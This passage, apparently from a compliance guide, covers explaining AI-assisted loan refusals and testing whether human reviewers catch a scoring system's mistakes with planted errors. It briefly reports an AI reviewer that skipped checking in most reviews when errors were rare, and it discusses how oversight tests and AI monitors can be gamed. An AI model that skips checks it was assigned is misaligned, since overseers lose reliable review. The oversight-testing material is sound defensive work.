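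This average can hide a serious weakness. Anchors comes second because its top rating for brevity offsets the lowest possible rating for stability, a property the researchers consider mandatory under Article 86. A short explanation is of little use to an applicant if the reason could change each time the bank runs the software.

The ratings are also uncertain. ChatGPT supplied the first estimates, and the researchers revised all of them after reviewing the literature. The ranking of methods did not change when they varied the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they did not vary the ratings. Raising DiCE's stability rating from 1 to 2 would increase its score to 0.71 and put it ahead of Anchors.

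Sovrano and colleagues leave tests in real organisations to future work and warn that a high score does not prove compliance. A score of 0.80 doesn't mean that a letter full of SHAP values would meet 80% of Article 86, because the letter would leave out the officer's part in the decision.

The list of properties is probably more useful to the bank than the ranking. The data science team could write a short note covering each property for the bank's own system. It would name the comparison group, describe how the software groups inputs such as age, and report how often the main reasons change when the team reruns or retrains the model. It would also list conclusions readers should not draw, as an Explanation Card does. With the simple points rule, the team could skip most of this work.

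### A record of the decision

Software can compute the reasons for a score again later, as long as the bank has kept the inputs and the right version of the model. It can't recover what the officer was thinking. The bank therefore needs a log that combines both:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Application and time | No. 4711, 9 May 2028, 10:42 |
| Model version | 3.2 |
| Inputs and sources | Two years in current job (application form); €2,800 a month (payslip); one missed payment (credit bureau, matched by name) |
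| Output | 608 points, threshold 620 |
| Explanation shown to the officer | Screen version 5 |
| Officer's action | Followed the score at 10:51 |
| Officer's reason | "Recent missed payment. Did not open the original record." |
| Letter | Template version 7, sent 9 May 2028 |

The officer should enter his reason when he decides, whether he follows the score or overrides it. Recording what he checked also helps. The entry above shows that nobody opened the payment record, which would matter if the applicant later disputed it.

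The bank should log the explanations it gives to applicants too. A 2019 consultation draft of *Explaining decisions made with AI*, by the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, suggested storing a reference number, a time stamp and a link for each one. If an applicant complains six months later, the bank can see exactly what it told her, even if it has since changed its template.

### Two explanations of the same score

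The officer's explanation should help him check the score before he decides. For the loan application, his screen might show this:

> **Score: 608. Threshold: 620.**
>
> One missed payment lowered the score by 30 points. Without it, the score would be 638.
>
> **Check this record.** The credit bureau matched it by name only, and the address on it differs from the one on the application. [Open the original record]
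>
> The score does not account for why the applicant missed the payment.
>
> **You can follow the score, override it or ask the applicant for more information.** Please give your reason and say what you checked.

This text identifies the one fact that determines the result and links to the evidence, rather than making a case that the applicant is a bad risk, because explanations seem to help most when people can use them to verify the answer. The bank can show the warning about the address only if the supplier passes on the original record, which depends on the contract.

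If the officer misses the warning, the letter gives the applicant a chance to find the mistake:

> We are sorry that we cannot offer you a loan.
>
> **How we decided.** Our scoring system gave your application 608 points. We normally lend to applicants with at least 620. A loan officer read your application and followed the score. He did not check the original payment record. The score had a strong influence on our decision.
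>
> **What we considered.** The system used three facts about you: two years in your current job, an income of €2,800 a month and one missed payment in the past two years. The missed payment counted most against you. Without it, you would have reached 620 points.
>
> **Please check the missed payment.** The credit bureau told us that you owed Halden Finance €85 on 14 September 2027 and did not pay on time. If you have never borrowed from this company, or if you paid on time, please tell us. We will check the record and reconsider your application.
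>
> **Your rights.** You can give us your view, ask for a new review or ask for more information, free of charge. Please email explanations@bank.example or call the number above. We will reply within one month. You can also complain to the authorities listed on the back of this letter.

The letter gives the lender and the date, but not the address on the record. That address may belong to a stranger, and the bank should not reveal it to the applicant. The officer can use the address to catch the error before the letter goes out.

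Writing "a loan officer carefully reviewed your application" would be misleading and inconsistent with the log, even if the bank's lawyers are uncomfortable admitting that the officer did not check the record. To avoid having to make that admission, the bank can require officers to open the record before they refuse anyone because of it.

Before using the template, the communications team could show it to a dozen customers. Each would read it as if it were about them, then say what counted most against them, which fact they should check and whom they would contact. If several people answer that they need a higher income, the team should rewrite the letter. The team could also tell some readers beforehand that they have never dealt with Halden Finance, then see whether they notice the mistake. This small test can reveal confusing sentences, but it can't show what share of real applicants would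 understand the letter.

### Who answers when an applicant asks for more?

The AI Act sets no deadline for answering a request under Article 86. The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center recommends following the GDPR, which requires an answer without undue delay and normally within one month. Under its recommendations, the bank would reply free of charge, and electronically if the request came that way. A complex system may justify a longer wait, but the bank should then tell the applicant why and when she can expect an answer.

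Most applicants won't know which law they are using. If a request doesn't name one, the manual advises answering it under both the GDPR and Article 86 in a single reply. In the loan case, the named employee should also check the consumer credit rules. An applicant who writes "Why did you turn me down?" has asked for an explanation even if she cites no article, so staff in branches and on the telephone need to recognise such questions and pass them on.

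When Article 86 doesn't apply, for example because the bank didn't use a high-risk system, the manual recommends replying anyway and explaining why. It includes a model letter for this too. The bank should first check whether another law entitles the person to an explanation, because a correct answer about Article 86 could otherwise mislead her about her rights.

People also have to know that they can ask. The manual suggests telling them this when the bank collects their data or uses the system, and again in the decision letter. If the bank mentions it only in the privacy policy, few applicants are likely to remember it when they receive a refusal.

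The ICO wants people to be able to contact the team that reviews disputed decisions, and suggests that someone who made the original decision should take part in the review. At the bank, the loan officer could explain what he checked, but he may defend his own refusal. A colleague who hasn't seen his decision could read the file first and then discuss it with him.

### What happens when the model changes?

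Before the bank installs a new version of the model, the product manager could run 200 past applications through it and compare the scores and reasons with the old version's. The reasons can change even if accuracy doesn't. If the main reason changes in 60 of the applications, the data science team should find out why, and the communications team may have to revise the letter. The bank also needs to keep the old version, or at least the stored reasons, to answer questions about earlier decisions.

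New inputs, a different threshold, a new data source or a redesigned screen should trigger the same check. For example, raising the threshold from 620 to 630 doesn't change the model, but it makes every template that mentions 620 wrong.

Explanations can also get worse without an update if applicants start to differ from the people in the training data. Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, calls the resulting backlog "explainability debt" and proposes measuring it every week. TRACE gives each explanation a quality score from three components:

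quality = 0.5 × coverage + 0.3 × agreement + 0.2 × stability

Coverage is the share of variation in the prediction that the eight most important SHAP inputs account for. Agreement measures how similarly SHAP and LIME rank the inputs. Stability measures how little explanations for similar decisions change from week to week. An explanation with values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9 would score 0.76, just above the 0.75 threshold in Pathak's case study. Explainability debt is the share of sampled decisions for which no available method reaches the threshold.

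The case study covers one fraud detection system over one year. The system's accuracy stayed at 98.46%, while the reported debt rose from 0.11 to 0.23. Pathak claims that the trend predicted, six months ahead, when the debt would exceed a limit of 0.25. The published figures don't support this. The debt was 0.17 in week 26 and would have reached 0.25 by week 36 at the stated growth of 0.008 a week. In week 52 it was 0.23, still below the limit.

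The measure is also flawed because it lowers an explanation's score when SHAP and LIME disagree, even if neither is wrong. Nor does a high score mean that an officer or applicant could use the explanation. In the loan case, for example, the explanation about the stranger's missed payment could get a perfect score every week.

TRACE also overstates how much it can help with legal compliance. It treats Article 13 of the AI Act as in force since August 2026, although EU lawmakers had postponed it. That article sets no numerical threshold for explanations, and the Act excludes systems for detecting financial fraud from its list of high-risk credit systems.

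A simpler version of the idea is still worth adopting. Every month, the bank could check a sample of explanations and report results separately for refusals and for large loans, so that the many easy approvals don't hide problems in the decisions that matter most. Someone could trace each stated reason back to the log and the original record. This would take longer than scoring explanations automatically, but it could catch a missed payment that belongs to someone else.

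### Where procedures become paperwork

An organisation can have all these documents and still fail to explain a decision. In Pathak's account, the company had installed SHAP and LIME, and its dashboards showed no problems. When auditors asked about one rejected transaction, staff could not explain the rejection to the required standard. Nobody had checked whether the software's output would answer such a question.

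Evidence from the UK suggests that organisations can also have a procedure for human review but carry out little of it. The ICO examined more than 30 employers' use of automated recruitment tools and found that they often relied on the tools alone, without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies its draft guidance on automated decisions, likewise refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. These employers may not be typical, and lenders face different rules. But a bank should not assume that officers review files just because its procedure requires them to.

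Requests for explanation can fail in a similar way. The Austrian manual cites several empirical studies in which organisations often ignored requests for information or gave answers that did not meet the legal requirements. One named owner and a register make a request harder to lose, but don't guarantee a useful answer.

Penalties may add to the problem. According to the manual, the AI Act sets no direct fine for violating Article 86, but it sets one for failing to tell people about the use of a high-risk system. A bank that cares only about fines under the AI Act would therefore put more effort into the notice than the explanation. The GDPR partly corrects this, because violating its right of access can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of the bank's worldwide annual turnover.

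The model letter can also become a formality. An employee could enter "payment history" as the data and "creditworthiness" as the criteria, and the applicant would learn almost nothing. Senior managers could look for warning signs, such as officers who enter the same reason in every file or letters that never mention a specific fact. They could also count how many explanations lead to a corrected record or a changed decision. If the bank sends thousands of letters and never corrects anything, the letters probably don't help people find mistakes, although it's possible that the bank's data is excellent.

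### How much should a small organisation do?

The ICO accepts that one person may fill several roles in a small organisation. TRAIBER.NRW advises companies to first find out whether they are a provider or a deployer and whether their system is high-risk. It expects high-risk systems to require considerable effort, while many everyday uses, such as spell checking or product recommendations, bring few duties and manageable work.

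The manual's rule of thumb is that explanations should meet a higher standard as the possible harm increases. Company size matters less on this view, and Article 86 makes no exception for small deployers. An applicant who can't get a mortgage because of a stranger's missed payment suffers the same harm whether the lender has 20 employees or 20,000. A small lender can spend less on committees and software, but it still has to know the real reasons for its decisions.

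Good records may save an organisation time. Suppose a lender handles 1,000 applications a year and 20 people ask for an explanation. If an employee needs four hours to reconstruct each decision from emails and old files, the answers take 80 hours. Spending one minute to log each application would add about 17 hours a year. If the log cut the time per answer to half an hour, the total would fall to 27 hours. With these invented figures, a lender that got only two requests a year would lose time, though it would still have better evidence if one of those applicants went to court.

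A small lender has less power to negotiate with suppliers, so its choice of product matters more. If it chooses a scorecard that its staff can read, it needs no separate explanation software and little technical help. It could manage with a one-page register of decisions, a spreadsheet as its log, and a letter template that names the main reason and the record that supports it. One employee could answer requests, and a colleague could check a few refusals each month against the original records.

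## How can an organisation test whether its reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

To measure what share of wrong scores its officers accept, the bank has to know which scores are wrong. It can therefore plant errors, by putting outputs it knows are wrong among ordinary cases. Having a colleague recheck a few refusals each month may find mistakes, but it won't tell the bank what share of them officers accept.

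*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts tests of this kind with checklists. An auditor can quickly use a checklist to confirm that officers know about automation bias, but officers who know about it may still miss wrong scores. A test gives better evidence, though it costs more and needs people who can run experiments. The paper suggests combining the two, for example by testing reviewers when a checklist gives no clear result.

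### A test before launch

Suppose the bank has 40 loan officers. Before it starts using the scoring system, it randomly assigns half of them to a screen with explanations and half to one without. Each officer then judges 100 realistic applications, 10 of which contain a planted error. If each officer judges 40 applications a day, the test takes 100 working days of staff time.

To prepare an error, the bank can adapt a procedure from *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI's judgement in science. Someone independently establishes the right answer, keeps a verified copy, and then makes one known change. The bank should run the changed file through the scoring system so that officers see the score and explanation the system would produce. It also has to leave evidence of the error where officers can find it, such as an original payment record that shows a different address.

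*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on company accounts with errors that included out-of-date figures, another company's figures and swapped digits. A bank could use the same kinds of errors in loan files, such as last year's salary, a stranger's missed payment, or an income of €8,200 instead of €2,800.

The bank should also remove information from some files. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, and together they caught 93. The seven that none caught were all omissions. People may miss different errors than AI reviewers do, but a missing note that the applicant had disputed a payment is probably harder to notice than a wrong number.

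Litvak did not measure false alarms, where reviewers reject correct scores, but the bank can, because 90 of its 100 applications have correct scores. Before the test, the bank should set the largest share of errors that reviewers may accept and the largest share of correct scores they may reject.

With 200 judgements of planted errors in each group, the bank has about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accepted errors from 20% to 10%. Detecting a smaller fall would take more judgements. Officers should also get different errors, because if they all judge the same ten, the result depends too much on how hard those ten are. A third group without scores could show how many errors officers would miss anyway.

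### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose the bank decides that officers may accept at most 5% of wrong scores. If their true rate is *p*, the chance that they accept none of *n* planted errors is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If officers accepted 5% of the AI's errors, the chance that they would accept none of 59 would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So if they accept none of 59, the bank can conclude with 95% confidence that their true acceptance rate is below 5%. With 58 errors, the chance would be 5.1%, just above the 5% limit for that confidence level.

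A test with only a few planted errors proves little. If officers catch all five errors in a test, the share of wrong scores they accept could still be as high as 45%. Officers who accept 30% of wrong scores would catch all five about one time in six.

Now suppose officers accept 3 of the 59 errors. That is 5.1%, which looks close to the limit, but the true rate could be as high as 12.6%. At that rate, they would still accept three or fewer in about 5% of such tests. To show that the rate is below 5% despite some accepted errors, the bank needs a larger test:

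| Errors accepted | Planted errors needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |
| 3 | 153 |

The bank has to choose a row before the test starts. If it plans for 59, sees one accepted error and then extends the test to 93, it gives itself a second chance to pass, and the 95% no longer holds.

Small tests are also more likely to fail good reviewers. Officers who accept only 2% of wrong scores would pass the 59-error test 30% of the time, but would pass the 153-error test, which allows three accepted errors, 63% of the time.

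These calculations assume that the judgements are independent, and the results apply to the team's average. They don't show whether a 5% limit is realistic. In the used-car experiment, people accepted about 60% of wrong advice, so a bank that sets a 5% limit may find that neither screen passes. It would then have to redesign the screen or the work rather than quietly raise the limit.

### Monitoring after launch

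Officers may check more carefully in a test than in their ordinary work, so the bank also has to monitor that work. It can ask colleagues to review a random sample of files again without seeing the score or the first decision. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) gives 10% as an example sampling rate and recommends including different outcomes, such as approvals and refusals.

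Suppose colleagues recheck 100 of 1,000 files in a month and find four scores based on wrong facts, three of which the officers had followed. With only four cases, the true rate at which officers follow such scores could be anywhere from 19% to 99%. The bank would have to combine many months of results to get a useful estimate, but could get one much sooner by planting errors.

Second reviews also let the bank separate the override rate for right scores from the rate for wrong ones. It can combine these with other indicators, though each has more than one possible explanation:

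| Indicator | Warning sign | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides of wrong scores | Officers override few of them | The second reviewer had information the officer lacked |
| Overrides of right scores | Officers override many of them | The second reviewer missed something |
| Time per case | Officers decide faster than they could open the records | The files were easy |
| Appeals upheld | The bank upholds many | Its letters help applicants find mistakes |

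To judge whether a reviewer decided too quickly, the bank needs to know how long a proper review takes. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), suggests estimating this by going through the process several times with reviewers. Appeals reveal only the mistakes people complain about, and someone who wrongly got a loan has little reason to complain.

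If second reviewers keep finding wrong scores, the bank should fix the system rather than rely on officers to be more alert. The EDPS advises against using a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm.

### Planting errors without harming applicants

A reviewer who rarely comes across errors may stop looking for them. In *Counting the Bandages*, when only 2% of drafts contained an error, the AI reviewer checked nothing in three out of four reviews. But whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. That result concerns an AI model, but people also tend to miss rare targets, so the bank could keep planting errors after launch.

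The EDPS recommends introducing such anomalies regularly, as long as they do not affect individuals. The safest way is to invent applicants. The software can mark their files invisibly, so that the bank sends no letters, pays out no loans and makes no credit bureau enquiries. It should also keep these files out of its statistics and training data, and count them as part of officers' workload so that real applicants don't wait longer.

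Changing a real applicant's file is riskier. If the bank does this at all, it should reveal the change before the decision takes effect, restore the file and have somebody decide again. If an officer misses several planted errors, the bank should recheck that officer's recent decisions about real applicants.

### What airports learned from false threats

Airports have long used planted errors to test screeners, the security officers who inspect X-ray images of passengers' bags. Software for *threat image projection* inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into 1–4% of the bag images and records whether screeners notice. When a screener reports an inserted threat, the software immediately reveals that it was fake, and the screener inspects the bag again without it.

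Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They asked how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' results that reflects real differences instead of chance.

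About 100 images gave a reliability of 0.7 when the images were hard enough, which is adequate for a first indication or for comparing groups. If results have consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8. That took 214 images on average. They found that reliability rose as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts:

r₂ = k × r₁ / [1 + (k − 1) × r₁]

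Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test and r₂ that of a test k times as long. Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.7 raises its reliability to 0.82.

If a loan officer reviewed forty files a day and 3% of them contained planted errors, he would need about 83 working days to see 100 such files and 178 to see 214. The difficulty of loan files may vary more or less than that of X-rays, so these figures are only a rough guide. But they suggest that a bank should be slow to judge one officer by a few missed errors.

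False threats also have to stay difficult. As screeners' average detection rate rose towards 90%, their results became harder to tell apart, and the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had only learned to recognise the images. They recommend replacing the easiest images.

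The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose detection rate for false threats was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing these tests. But screeners detected a smaller share of the real items than of the false threats, perhaps because some projected images look artificial. A bank whose officers catch 90% of planted errors therefore shouldn't assume that they catch 90% of real ones. Results from planted errors are more useful for comparing screens or tracking changes over time.

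Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the software shows that it contains no false threat. A loan officer could make the same mistake after learning that a suspicious file is not a test.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Many decisions, such as refusing a loan, have no known right answer, which is the strongest objection to testing reviewers this way. Langer and colleagues add that a system cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so experts may disagree about whether an output is wrong.

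The bank could have several experienced officers assess each file independently, without seeing the score, and test reviewers only on cases where the officers agree. This excludes the difficult cases, where oversight may matter most. The officers may also agree because they share a prejudice, and a reviewer with the same prejudice would then be marked correct.

The bank could also wait to see which borrowers default. Suppose officers approve 200 applicants despite low scores, and 12% of them default, compared with 11% of borrowers who just passed the threshold. The overrides would look reasonable as a group, although the bank still couldn't say which of them were right. To learn about refusals, it would have to lend to a random sample of people it would normally refuse, which costs money and may leave some of them with debts they can't repay.

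When a bank plants a factual error, such as a missed payment that wasn't the applicant's, it knows the error is wrong even if it can't know whether she would have repaid. Tests with planted errors are therefore the strongest evidence a bank can get, but they cover only part of an officer's job. An officer could catch every factual error and still follow scores that are unfair to some applicants.

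A bank can test its loan officers for some kinds of unfairness without knowing which applicants should get a loan. It could create many pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender and randomly assign them to officers. If officers follow the AI's low scores more often for women than for men, they are treating some applicants wrongly.

### Gaming and surveillance

Officers could learn to recognise invented applicants or warn each other that a test is under way. They could also reject more scores than usual during the test, which the bank would notice if it counted how many correct scores they rejected.

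The organisation could also cheat by planting obvious errors, testing only its best officers or repeating the test until they pass. Officers who accept 5% of errors have about a 5% chance of passing the 59-error test on a single attempt, but a 22% chance of passing at least one of five attempts. Someone who is not responsible for the system's success should therefore design the test, and the organisation should record every attempt.

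Tests can also make officers afraid to disagree with the system. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring can have this effect and gives an example from Polish employment offices. A handbook stated that the system recorded every change staff made, and a trainer warned them they would have to explain corrections. Staff rarely went against the algorithm because they feared punishment for errors.

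A bank can reduce this fear by telling officers that it plants errors and explaining why. It can use the results mainly to improve the screen, the workload and the training. The EDPS likewise recommends looking for the underlying causes of failures instead of scapegoats. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their results, but a bank that did so would give officers a stronger reason to game the test.

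### Do regulators ask for such tests?

Data protection authorities suggest testing reviewers with planted errors but do not require it. In its draft guidance, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says organisations may use recurring "mystery shopping", in which they introduce misleading data or outputs and check whether reviewers notice. The authority published its final guidance in July 2025, according to its press release *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). The EDPS wrote its checklist for EU institutions and does not intend it as a formal compliance test.

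In *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, the UK's ICO lists mystery shopping only as an option. It expects organisations to document a sampling method, sample size, target accuracy rates and acceptable tolerances for testing the AI system, but not for testing its human reviewers. EU aviation rules are stricter and require extra training for screeners who detect too few fake threats.

The AI Act does not expressly require such a test. DIN's draft of the voluntary standard on human oversight has a clause on automation bias and human factors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar measure for AI developers, the share of planted flaws that both AI monitors and human reviewers miss.

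Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, organisations could present almost any arrangement as compliant and justify it afterwards. But they recognise that extensive testing could overburden small companies. A small lender with three officers could still plant 59 errors over several months, although it would learn more about the team than about any one officer.

### Turning legal standards into numbers

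Some researchers want organisations to translate vague legal terms into thresholds that software can check. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, propose 43 such criteria for generative AI under the AI Act. For robustness, meaning how well a system withstands attempts to make it fail, they calculate the required pass rate as:

threshold = max(floor, baseline − tolerated decline)

The baseline is the rate the provider claims in its documentation, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or standard. If the provider claims 95% and tolerates a decline of 3 points, and the floor is 90%, the system must pass at least 92% of the tests. The organisation records all three numbers and their sources so an auditor can dispute them. However, a provider can lower its threshold by claiming a lower rate, though never below the floor.

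Paul and Nandy tried their criteria on two systems. For a financial advice chatbot, the software found the same eight problems as a manual audit, in 18 hours of work instead of 72. They accept that broader tests are necessary, that courts may interpret the Act differently, and that passing shows only that a system meets the written criteria.

One of the eight problems, concerning human oversight, was that the company reviewed only 50 of the chatbot's 12,000 daily answers. According to the software, this was far too few to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence. Paul and Nandy do not show the calculation, and the number of reviews needed depends on what they mean by detecting a 5% deviation. If 5% of answers are bad, reviewing 59 a day would be enough to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The company might need to review as many as 385 a day to estimate the share of bad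 answers to within 5 percentage points.

Their seven criteria for oversight include whether the system waits for approval, whether reviews happen on time, whether the sample is large enough and whether reviewers can keep up with the queue. None measures whether reviewers notice mistakes, so someone who approved every answer on time without reading it could satisfy all seven.

A bank could set a threshold for this too, such as "officers accept at most 5% of planted factual errors", and record its reasons and results. An auditor could then challenge the 5% limit or ask for harder errors. But the threshold would not cover mistakes that nobody thought to plant, or a scoring rule that uses correct facts unfairly. For example, officers who notice whenever a stranger's missed payment appears in an applicant's file could still refuse parents whose income is low only because they are on leave.
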